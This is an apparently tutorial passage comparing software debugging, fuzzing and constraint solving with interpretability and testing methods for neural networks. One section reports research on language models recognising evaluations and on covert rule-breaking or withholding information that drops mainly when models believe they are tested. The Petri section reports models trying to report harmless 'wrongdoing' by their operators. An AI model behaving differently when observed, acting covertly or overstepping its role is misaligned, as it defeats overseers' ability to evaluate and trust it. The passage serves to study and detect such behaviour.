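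Many of a debugger's features are unnecessary for a neural network. Hooks can read every activation, and the architecture determines in advance which part of the network produces each value, so there is no need for a watchpoint to find out. The layers of a standard transformer run in a fixed order, so a call stack would add no information. Repeating a run requires the same input, random seed, and hardware and software settings, but not a recorder like rr.

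However, a single step in a network does far more than a single instruction. In `check`, the breakpoint came after one addition with one result. A transformer layer applies all its weights to each token and may produce thousands of numbers, so the analyst learns little from just reading them.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. For example, at x = 8, the small network ReLU(3x − 22) − 2·ReLU(3x − 21) + ReLU(3x − 20) has activations 2, 3 and 4 and outputs 2 − 6 + 4 = 0. Setting the second neuron to zero changes the output to 6. At x = 7, the same ablation changes nothing because the neuron is already at zero. An ablation therefore measures a component's importance on particular inputs, and a neuron that has no effect on one input may be essential on another.

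### Activation patching

Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. An analyst can do the same to `check` in a debugger by running it on 6, stopping at the comparison, and changing the 23 in `eax` to 26, the value from the run on 7. When the analyst resumes the run, the function now returns 1, so the value in `eax` fully accounts for the difference between the two results.

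In a network, one activation usually accounts for only part of the difference. If the source run provides the activation and the target run receives it, the share of the difference restored is:

share = (patched output − target output) / (source output − target output)

A share of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a share of 1, or 100%, means that it reproduced the source run's output. Here are the results for the small network when the source run is x = 7, with an output of 1, and the target run is x = 6 or x = 8, both with an output of 0:

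| Activation copied from x = 7 | Output in the run on 6 | Share | Output in the run on 8 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0 | 0% | −2 | −200% |
| Second neuron | 0 | 0% | 6 | 600% |
| Third neuron | 1 | 100% | −3 | −300% |
| All three | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Both comparisons concern the same output at x = 7, but their explanations differ. The third neuron alone explains why the network accepts 7 and not 6, whereas all three neurons matter to why it accepts 7 and not 8, the second most of all. A claim that a component "explains" a behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input used for comparison.

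The figure of 600% also shows a weakness of the method. Copying the second neuron's activation into the run on 8 gives the activations 2, 0 and 4, a combination that no input to this network produces. The output is then 6, although the network never exceeds 1 on a real input. A debugger can also put a program into an impossible state, but the program may then crash and alert the analyst, whereas a network nearly always returns a plausible-looking number.

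Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching* (2023) that the choice of comparison also matters in real language models. Some researchers had made the second input by adding random noise to the representations of certain words, while others swapped in different words. The two methods could identify different parts of the model as important. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, because noise is more likely to push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

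Patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects together from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each activation changes. In the run on 8, the gradients for the three neurons are their output weights, 1, −2 and 1. Going from 8 to 7 changes their activations by −2, −3 and −3. Multiplying each gradient by the matching change gives −2, 6 and −3, the effects in the table. The estimate is exact here because only a weighted sum follows these neurons. In a deep network, later layers make the relationship nonlinear, so the estimate can be wrong.

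### Names in GPT-2 small

The best-known early use of these methods on a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary", and patched and ablated heads to see which ones affected the difference.

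Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared, and others use that signal to steer the attention of later heads away from "John". These later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The researchers hadn't designed the circuit, and the model was much larger than the toy networks in which people had previously traced whole algorithms.

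The model is tiny by current standards, and the sentences all followed a few templates, so the circuit is mostly of historical interest. But one surprising result is still important. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the difference between the two scores fell by only about 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before began copying the name instead.

### When the rest of the network compensates

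When one component of a network is ablated, later components may make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. This makes ablation misleading, because an essential component may appear almost irrelevant. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that after they ablated an attention layer, a later one often compensated in part. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards having backups.

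Some of the compensation is a side effect of layer normalisation. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, (3, 4), each written by a different head. In a simplified form of normalisation, the network divides both by the vector's length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8). If the researcher ablates the first head, the stream becomes (0, 4), its length is 4, and the result is (0, 1). The second head's contribution grows from 0.8 to 1 although its output is still 4. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could restore up to 30% of the ablated head's direct effect, and that self-repair was noisy, sometimes undoing only part of the damage and sometimes overcorrecting.

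Software can have backups too, but programmers usually design them, and an analyst can read the code that switches to them. If an analyst deletes a line of `check`, no other line takes over. In a network, a researcher can measure a component's direct contribution by holding all later components at their original activations during the ablation, so that they can't compensate. This also puts the network into another state that might never occur naturally. It seems best to report the ablation's effect both with and without the later components held fixed, since a large gap between the two is evidence of self-repair.

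### Attribution graphs

Patching measures the effect of a chosen component. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that instead maps how a model arrives at a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain how to build these maps, called attribution graphs, in *Circuit Tracing*. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates the MLP layers' computation instead of reconstructing their activations. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents.

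They then run the original model on one prompt and record it. They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their recorded values, and add correction terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Fixing so much also makes the connections between latents linear, so each latent's input is a simple sum. The contribution of one latent to another is:

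contribution = activation of the earlier latent × weight of the connection between them

Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt produces far too many arrows, so the researchers discard the weak ones and group similar latents by hand.

One graph shows how Haiku completes the statement that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker route also runs directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

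Another graph shows how the model adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the size of the sum while another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so questioning it would not have revealed the two routes in the graph.

The published examples are the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some failures come from the correction terms, which can account for much of the result but have no interpretation. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, it can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the most interesting part of the computation.

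Later work addresses both the effort involved and the gaps in the method. In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source version of the method for small open-weight models, so outsiders could make their own graphs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to attention by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

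Researchers may also be able to trace circuits without a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced them through ordinary MLP neurons. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They also returned to the question about state capitals and found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. If this works on other tasks, researchers would not need to train a transcoder and would avoid the errors it introduces. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so the graphs could be harder to read.

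### Programs and models that recognise a test

Dynamic analysis only shows what a system does while someone is observing it, and some malware behaves differently when observed. In *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware* (2008), Chen, Andersen and colleagues compared how more than 6,000 samples behaved on an ordinary machine, under a debugger and in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). About 40% showed less malicious behaviour under the debugger, and about 4% in the virtual machine.

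These rates are old, but the practice has continued. Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022) examined 45,375 Windows samples from 2010 to 2019 and found a slight increase of 12% in the prevalence of evasive malware. So if a suspicious program does nothing in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running it safely, that is only weak evidence that it is harmless.

Language models can often recognise tests as well. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time. Chance is 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. The models were asked directly, so the result doesn't show how often they consider whether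 they are being tested when nobody prompts them to.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to tests, but the researchers couldn't determine how much.

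Later that month, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced text suggesting that it was being tested. Its researchers then found directions in the model's activations associated with recognising a test and suppressed them while the model ran, which made some kinds of misbehaviour more frequent. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

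The comparison with malware is useful but limited. Malware writers add code to detect analysis, and an analyst can find that code and disable it. A language model can detect a test from the prompt itself, for instance because the scenario is too neat, without anyone writing such a check. This ability may be spread over many parts of the network.

A network can't detect a hook that only reads its activations, because the computation is the same with or without it. It may detect a hook that changes them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and identified the concept about 20% of the time.

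## Fuzzing programs and searching for unexpected model behaviour

A debugger shows what a program does with one input, but someone has to choose that input, and many faults appear only on inputs nobody thought to try. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs, often thousands per second.

A fuzzer that sends purely random bytes rarely gets far, because most programs reject malformed input almost immediately. Coverage-guided fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach something new. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michal Zalewski released in 2013, made this approach popular. Its main loop is short:

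```
queue = a few seed inputs
repeat:
    pick an input from the queue
    change it slightly
    run the program on it, recording the branches it takes
    if the program crashes or hangs:  save the input as a possible fault
    else if it took a new branch:     add the input to the queue
```

The queue preserves partial progress. If one change gets an input past a file-format check, later changes start from an input that already passes.

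### Counting branches

When AFL compiles a program, it gives each basic block a random number and inserts a few instructions at the start of the block:

```
counter[current XOR previous] += 1
previous = current >> 1
```

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ, and `>> 1` halves a number, dropping any remainder. Suppose block A has the number 12 and block B has 10. Going from A to B increases counter 12 (10 XOR 6), while going from B to A increases counter 9 (12 XOR 5). Without the halving, both moves would increase the same counter.

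AFL's counters record moves between blocks, called edges, and not just the blocks themselves. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of AFL that its successor still hosts but labels as outdated, explains that security flaws more often come from moving between blocks in an unexpected way than from reaching a new block. AFL also groups the counts into ranges, such as 4 to 7 and 32 to 127, so a block that runs twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 doesn't.

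The document compares several kinds of guidance on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files, starting from a dummy text file:

| Guidance | Edges reached |
|---|---|
| None (starting file only) | 163 |
| None (random changes) | 265 |
| New blocks | 1,130 |
| New edges | 2,070 |
| New edges and counts | 2,597 |

### Harnesses and sanitizers

A library has no starting point of its own, so the analyst writes a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into arguments for a function. This one is for `check`:

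```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    unsigned int x;
    if (size < 4) return 0;
    memcpy(&x, data, 4);
    if (check(x)) abort();
    return 0;
}
```

The call to `abort` crashes the program on purpose when `check` accepts the input. The call serves as the oracle, the rule for deciding whether an observed behaviour counts as a fault.

Faults don't always cause crashes. For example, if `print_last`, the function that prints the last text in a list, is given an empty list, it reads the 8 bytes before the list. Those bytes might hold an old address, in which case the program prints the wrong text and continues. Fuzzers therefore usually run programs with sanitizers, which are extra checks that the compiler inserts. AddressSanitizer puts forbidden zones around each piece of memory and stops the program if it tries to access one.

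But the empty list is a fault only if some part of the real program can pass one to `print_last`. In *Reactive Bottom-Up Testing*, Muralee, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues (2025) fuzz individual functions with few restrictions. When a function crashes, they use symbolic execution to work back through its callers, and discard the crash if no caller could cause it. Their tool found 28 of 48 known vulnerabilities in five projects, and six new ones elsewhere.

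A fuzzer also can't find faults in code that its harness never calls. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Google had used a harness written by a language model to find a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Google thought the flaw was probably two decades old and said that the existing human-written harnesses couldn't have found it. Broken harnesses hide faults too. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that repairing them exposed another OpenSSL flaw, which was 25 years old.

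### Finding the 7

Exactly one of the 2³² possible values of x passes `check`, so a fuzzer that picks values at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. At a million tries per second, that takes 72 minutes. If x had 64 bits, it would take over half a million years.

Coverage doesn't help here, because every wrong value takes the same path through the harness. An input that gives a total of 27 looks no better than one that gives four billion. (AFL would in fact find 7 quickly from a seed of 0, since it tries adding small numbers, but this wouldn't work for a larger key.)

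The solution is to split the comparison into one test per byte:

```c
unsigned int t = 3 * x + 5;
if ((t & 0xff) == 26)
    if ((t >> 8 & 0xff) == 0)
        if ((t >> 16 & 0xff) == 0)
            if ((t >> 24) == 0)
                abort();
```

Each correct byte now leads to a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the input. A run might go like this, with numbers in hexadecimal, where two digits make one byte and 26 is `1A`:

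| Input in the queue | Total | Correct bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 5A3C1E64 | 0EB45B31 | 0 |
| 5A3C1E07 | 0EB45A1A | 1 |
| 5A3C0007 | 0EB4001A | 2 |
| 5A000007 | 0E00001A | 3 |
| 00000007 | 0000001A | 4 |

If each try sets one of the four bytes of the latest input to a random value, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making the next step. Four steps take about 4,096 tries on average, roughly a millionth of the original number. AFL++ can split comparisons like this automatically when it compiles a program.

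### OSS-Fuzz and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google has run fuzzers continuously on open-source software since 2016. By May 2025, this service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams had built systems that searched for flaws in C and Java projects and fixed them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

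DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a successful task as any of several scored submissions, such as an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, or a correct assessment of a bug report, so $152 is not the average cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found. This second figure overstates the cost of finding a flaw, because several teams often paid to find the same one and the money also covered the patches.

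*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competing systems combined fuzzers with language models. The models wrote Python scripts to generate promising inputs, and most teams used the models' failed attempts as seeds for the fuzzers. An attempt that nearly triggers a flaw may need only a small change to succeed.

To see how much of this an ordinary fuzzer could have done, Zhang and colleagues ran one for up to six hours at a time on the harnesses that could reach the planted flaws. In three runs it found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Java programs often expect structured input such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws also made the program run slowly or use too much memory, which fuzzers are bad at detecting.

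The scores for finding flaws show a similar split. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and came second overall in this category, but Theori, whose system gave language models the leading role, did best on Java. These comparisons are rough because several systems broke down during the contest, including those of the two teams closest to the winner. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Language models have improved since, so they may now contribute more.

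The teams had source code, which a reverse engineer with a stripped binary lacks. AFL can use the same loop without source code by running the binary in an emulator that records the branches taken.

### Replacing branches and crashes

A neural network has few useful branches to record. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input executed 100% of the code in most of the networks tested. A network also rarely crashes when its output is wrong. A fuzzer for networks therefore needs a different way to recognise new behaviour and a different oracle.

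Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a network. It is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. As an oracle, they compared the outputs of several networks trained for the same task, so nobody had to label the test images. If one driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

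DeepXplore starts with an input on which several networks agree. It uses gradients to change the input so that one network moves away from the shared answer while the others keep it, and so that an inactive neuron becomes active. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a road but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, averaging about one per second on a laptop. But disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, and the method misses errors that all the networks share.

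The small network ReLU(3x − 22) − 2·ReLU(3x − 21) + ReLU(3x − 20) shows a weakness of neuron coverage. With a threshold of zero, the input 8 activates all three neurons, so this one test achieves 100% coverage, but the network's output is 0. The only whole number that produces an output of 1 is 7, which activates only the third neuron and so adds nothing to the coverage.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) made a similar objection, citing a finding that 25 random images achieved nearly 100% coverage of a network that read handwritten digits. The TensorFuzz tool compares whole lists of activations. It keeps an input if its activations are more than a chosen distance from those of every input kept so far.

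Odena and Goodfellow added a deliberately unsafe calculation to a network trained to read digits. In all ten runs, TensorFuzz found an input that made the network produce an invalid number, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 tries. They also compared a 32-bit network with a copy rounded to 16 bits. The two networks agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for 70% of the images TensorFuzz started from, it found a nearby input on which they disagreed.

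The distance is hard to choose, however, because a large change in activations doesn't necessarily mean a change in behaviour. In the small network, the activations are (0, 0, 0) for 6, (0, 0, 1) for 7, (2, 3, 4) for 8 and (5, 6, 7) for 9. With a distance of 2, a search that starts from 6 would discard 7 as nothing new but keep 8, 9, 10 and every larger whole number, although the output for all of them is 0.

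### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Testers who use neuron coverage assume that tests with higher coverage find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on eight networks that classified images or steered cars. They modified two standard algorithms for creating adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) by adding a term that rewarded more varied activations. They then varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 sets of tests with different levels of coverage.

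They then measured how coverage correlated with the share of inputs that caused errors, with how natural the images looked, and with how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes:

| Of 64 results for each property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 | 21 |

So raising neuron coverage usually didn't help and often seemed to do harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that these are correlations and that neuron coverage may still have uses. They measured only one kind of fault, the adversarial error, which the algorithms were already searching for directly. Coverage might do better at finding faults that nobody knows how to search for, but this experiment didn't test that.

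Other work supports this, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because their coverage was high. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared a coverage-driven tool with a plain gradient-based attack. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the coverage-driven tool was less effective, and retraining networks on examples with higher coverage didn't produce a corresponding improvement.

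Defenders of coverage have mostly replaced the original measure. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) identify the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, then judge how varied a set of tests is by its effect on those neurons. They report that this helps engineers build more robust systems. Yuan and colleagues (2023) propose a measure based on how the activations in a whole layer vary together.

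Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, criticise this newer measure for lacking basic properties of coverage. For example, adding a test can lower the score, and running the same tests in a different order can change it. Researchers therefore still disagree about what a coverage measure for networks should do, and no version has become as useful as AFL's edge counters. Even for ordinary programs, coverage is only a guide. When Google announced the OpenSSL flaw, it warned that a fuzzer can execute every line of a function and still miss its bugs.

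This may be because a new branch in a program usually means a programmer wrote separate code for that case, while a newly active neuron doesn't mean anything similar.

### Tokens that training missed

Searches of language models have worked better when the researchers had a particular kind of fault in mind. One such fault comes from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers usually set its vocabulary before they train the model, sometimes from different text. A string may then have its own token but hardly ever appear in the training data, so the model learns almost nothing about it.

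In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found tokens that made models from the GPT-3 family behave unexpectedly. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked a model to repeat it, the model sometimes answered with the unrelated word "distribute".

Sander Land and Max Bartolo automated the search in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) by using a model's weights to pick out suspicious tokens. In many models, a token that never appears in training gets no useful updates to its embedding, and a common training technique called weight decay keeps shrinking the embedding's numbers towards zero. An unusually small embedding is therefore a sign of an under-trained token. Models that use the same weights for input and output need a different indicator, such as similarity to tokens known to be unused.

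Land and Bartolo then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious tokens. If it gave the correct token a probability below 1%, they counted the token as under-trained. In most models, roughly 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this criterion.

This search works because a vocabulary has perhaps 50,000 to 250,000 tokens, few enough for a computer to check every embedding, whereas nobody can check every prompt. The oracle is also simple, since a model should be able to repeat a word. Later tools look for other signs. GlitchHunter (2024) looks for clusters of embeddings, since these tokens tend to group together, while GlitchMiner (2024) uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model unusually uncertain about what comes next.

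### Checking answers against each other

Most questions have no oracle as simple as repeating a word. Software testers have long worked around this with metamorphic testing. A tester may not know the sine of some number x, but does know that sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). If a program gives two different results, it has a bug. In 2018, Tian and colleagues applied the idea to driving networks with DeepTest, which blurred or distorted images of a road and checked whether the steering changed more than it should.

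Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), on tasks where people can't easily judge whether a single answer is right. They found that a strong chess engine could give opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 made forecasts in which a sports record got worse over time, which is impossible. A model used for bail decisions sometimes released a defendant only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's record.

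A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. A forecaster can pass a check even if its forecasts are useless. For example, if it gives every event a 50% chance, its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, as they should. Still, Paleka and colleagues found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, so the checks are useful for forecasts about events that haven't happened yet.

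### Agents that audit models

Consistency checks need a rule that relates one answer to another. No such rule exists for many behaviours that developers worry about, such as deceiving a user or helping with something harmful over a long conversation. To look for these behaviours, researchers now have one language model test another.

Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target model calls, and continues for many turns. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for properties such as deception and flattery. Anthropic first tested Petri on 14 models, using 111 descriptions.

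The researchers looked more closely at conversations in which the target model discovered wrongdoing by the organisation it was working for. Some models tried to report it even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. The models seemed to respond partly to narrative cues and not only to the harm, which a person reading one or two transcripts could easily have missed.

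Petri resembles a fuzzer in that it starts from seeds, varies them and applies an oracle. But it has nothing like AFL's edge counters, so it can't detect whether a new conversation has exercised anything that earlier ones hadn't. The range of its tests depends on the descriptions people write and the variations the auditor generates.

Its oracle is also less reliable than a crash. Anthropic tested 11 models as judges for Bloom, a related tool it released in December 2025 that generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with the models' scores. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the researchers' ranking, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next with 0.75. Forty transcripts are too few to estimate how often a judge makes a rare but serious mistake.

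Language models used as judges can themselves fail consistency checks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two similar answers was better, then repeated the question with the answers in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer judges may do better, but the test is easy enough to repeat with each one.

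Small error rates matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model deceives the user in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a judge catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. In 10,000 conversations, the judge would catch about 9 of the 10 real cases, miss the other, and flag about 100 harmless conversations. Someone would have to read all 109 flagged conversations to find the real cases, just as a reverse engineer has to sort a fuzzer's crashes.

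In Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic added 70 scenarios and tried to make the tests harder to recognise. A model now checks the auditor's messages for realism before they reach the target, and the auditor rewrites those that look artificial.

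## Solving for inputs with constraint solvers

A fuzzer needs thousands of tries to find the input that `check` accepts, even with feedback on each correct byte. A constraint solver can work out the input without running the program. A tool first turns the code into equations in which the input is the unknown. The solver then either finds a value that satisfies them or proves that none exists.

Solvers can also determine whether any input to a neural network produces a given output. Testing can't do that unless it covers every input. But the number of cases for a solver to consider may double with every branch in a program and every neuron in a network.

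### Running a program on an unknown

James King described symbolic execution in 1976. A symbolic executor goes through a program one instruction at a time, as a processor does, but it stores formulas where the processor would store numbers. For `check`, the two compare like this:

| Instruction | Ordinary run, x = 6 | Symbolic run |
|---|---|---|
| multiply by 3 | 18 | 3x |
| add 5 | 23 | 3x + 5 |
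| compare with 26 | not equal | equal if 3x + 5 = 26 |

The fuzzing harness from the previous section crashes on purpose when `check` returns 1, so the program can now take two paths. The executor follows both and records a condition for each: 3x + 5 = 26 on the path that crashes, and 3x + 5 ≠ 26 on the other. Every later branch would add another condition. Any input that satisfies all the conditions on a path makes the real program take that path.

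To find an input that causes the crash, the executor gives the first condition to a solver. Subtracting 5 leaves 3x = 21. Dividing by 3 is risky on 32-bit integers because they wrap round, but multiplying both sides by 2,863,311,531 cancels the 3, since three times that number is 2 × 2³² + 1, which wraps round to 1. This leaves x = 7 as the only solution.

Many solvers treat each of the 32 bits of x as a true-or-false variable and translate the arithmetic into one large logical formula, instead of using algebra as above. A SAT (satisfiability) solver then searches for values that make the formula true. An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, accepts arithmetic and logic together and picks a method for each part.

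KLEE, a symbolic executor from 2008, works on the intermediate code that a compiler produces, so it normally needs the source code. The angr framework works directly on binaries, which makes it more useful to reverse engineers.

Symbolic execution also helps against some of the obfuscation described earlier. When an obfuscator adds a branch that runs only if x(x + 1) is odd, a solver can prove that no x satisfies the condition, and the executor drops the branch. The executor can also follow the flattened version of `check` without much difficulty, because `state` always holds a known number.

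### Path explosion

The trouble starts when a program has many paths. This loop counts the spaces in a text:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (text[i] == ' ') spaces++;
```

Each character may or may not be a space, regardless of the others, so a text of n characters has 2ⁿ paths, or about a million for 20 characters. At a million paths per second, an executor would need over 36,000 years to finish a text of 60 characters, although a person can describe the loop in one sentence. Researchers call this growth in the number of paths path explosion.

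Branches that depend on each other produce fewer paths than independent ones. Splitting the comparison in `check` into four one-byte tests, as in the previous section, produced five paths instead of 16 because each test ran only if the previous one succeeded. But if the input determines how many times a loop repeats, the number of paths may have no limit.

Tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. An executor can first explore paths that lead to new code. It can also merge paths that meet again, which leaves fewer conditions to solve but makes each one more complicated. A fuzzer can handle the easy branches, with a solver used only where the fuzzer gets stuck, such as at the unsplit comparison in `check`. Machine learning has barely been applied to this area. Of the 246 papers in *SoK*, only one is mainly about finding symbolic paths.

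A solver can also fail on a single path if the path's condition is hard enough. For example, a program might use a cryptographic hash function to scramble a password into a fixed-length number, then compare that number with a stored value. The comparison adds only one condition, but cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can work backwards from the result to the input.

### Every neuron is a branch

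A ReLU neuron behaves like an `if` statement because it is active only when its weighted sum is positive. Once an analyst fixes which neurons are active, the rest of a ReLU network is linear arithmetic.

To find an input for which the small network ReLU(3x − 22) − 2·ReLU(3x − 21) + ReLU(3x − 20) outputs 1, a solver could consider every combination of active and inactive neurons. Three neurons give 2³ = 8 combinations. Four of these contradict themselves. For instance, the first neuron is active only above 22/3 and the third is inactive only up to 20/3, so the first can't be active while the third is inactive. The other four match the straight pieces that static analysis found earlier:

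| Active neurons | Range of x | Output | Where the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | up to 20/3 | 0 | nowhere |
| third | 20/3 to 7 | 3x − 20 | x = 7 |
| second and third | 7 to 22/3 | 22 − 3x | x = 7 |
| all three | from 22/3 | 0 | nowhere |

The solver finds 7 and also proves that no other input works, including fractions.

Machine-learning researchers would more naturally look for such an input with gradients. They would start somewhere, calculate which direction raises the output, take a small step that way and repeat. This works from x = 6.8, because the output rises by 3 for every unit of x and leads the search up to 7. But the output is flat everywhere except between 20/3 and 22/3, so from x = 100 or x = 5 the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. A random starting point between 0 and 4,294,967,295 has about a 1 in 6.4 billion chance of landing between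 20/3 and 22/3, which is slightly worse than the chance of guessing the right whole number.

Trained networks are rarely this flat, and gradient searches find many errors in them. But a search that finds nothing may still have missed one.

### Reluplex

A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a solver can often answer questions about a network of this size while examining only a tiny share of these combinations.

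Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with a guess that violates some of the constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex handles ReLU the same way. It gives each neuron one variable for its input and another for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function before repairing them.

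The paper's example is a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether the output can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. All the values start at zero, and the solver makes these repairs:

| Repair | x | First neuron, in and out | Second neuron, in and out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Raise the output to the allowed range | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
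| Make the neurons add up to the output | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Match the first neuron's input to its output | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
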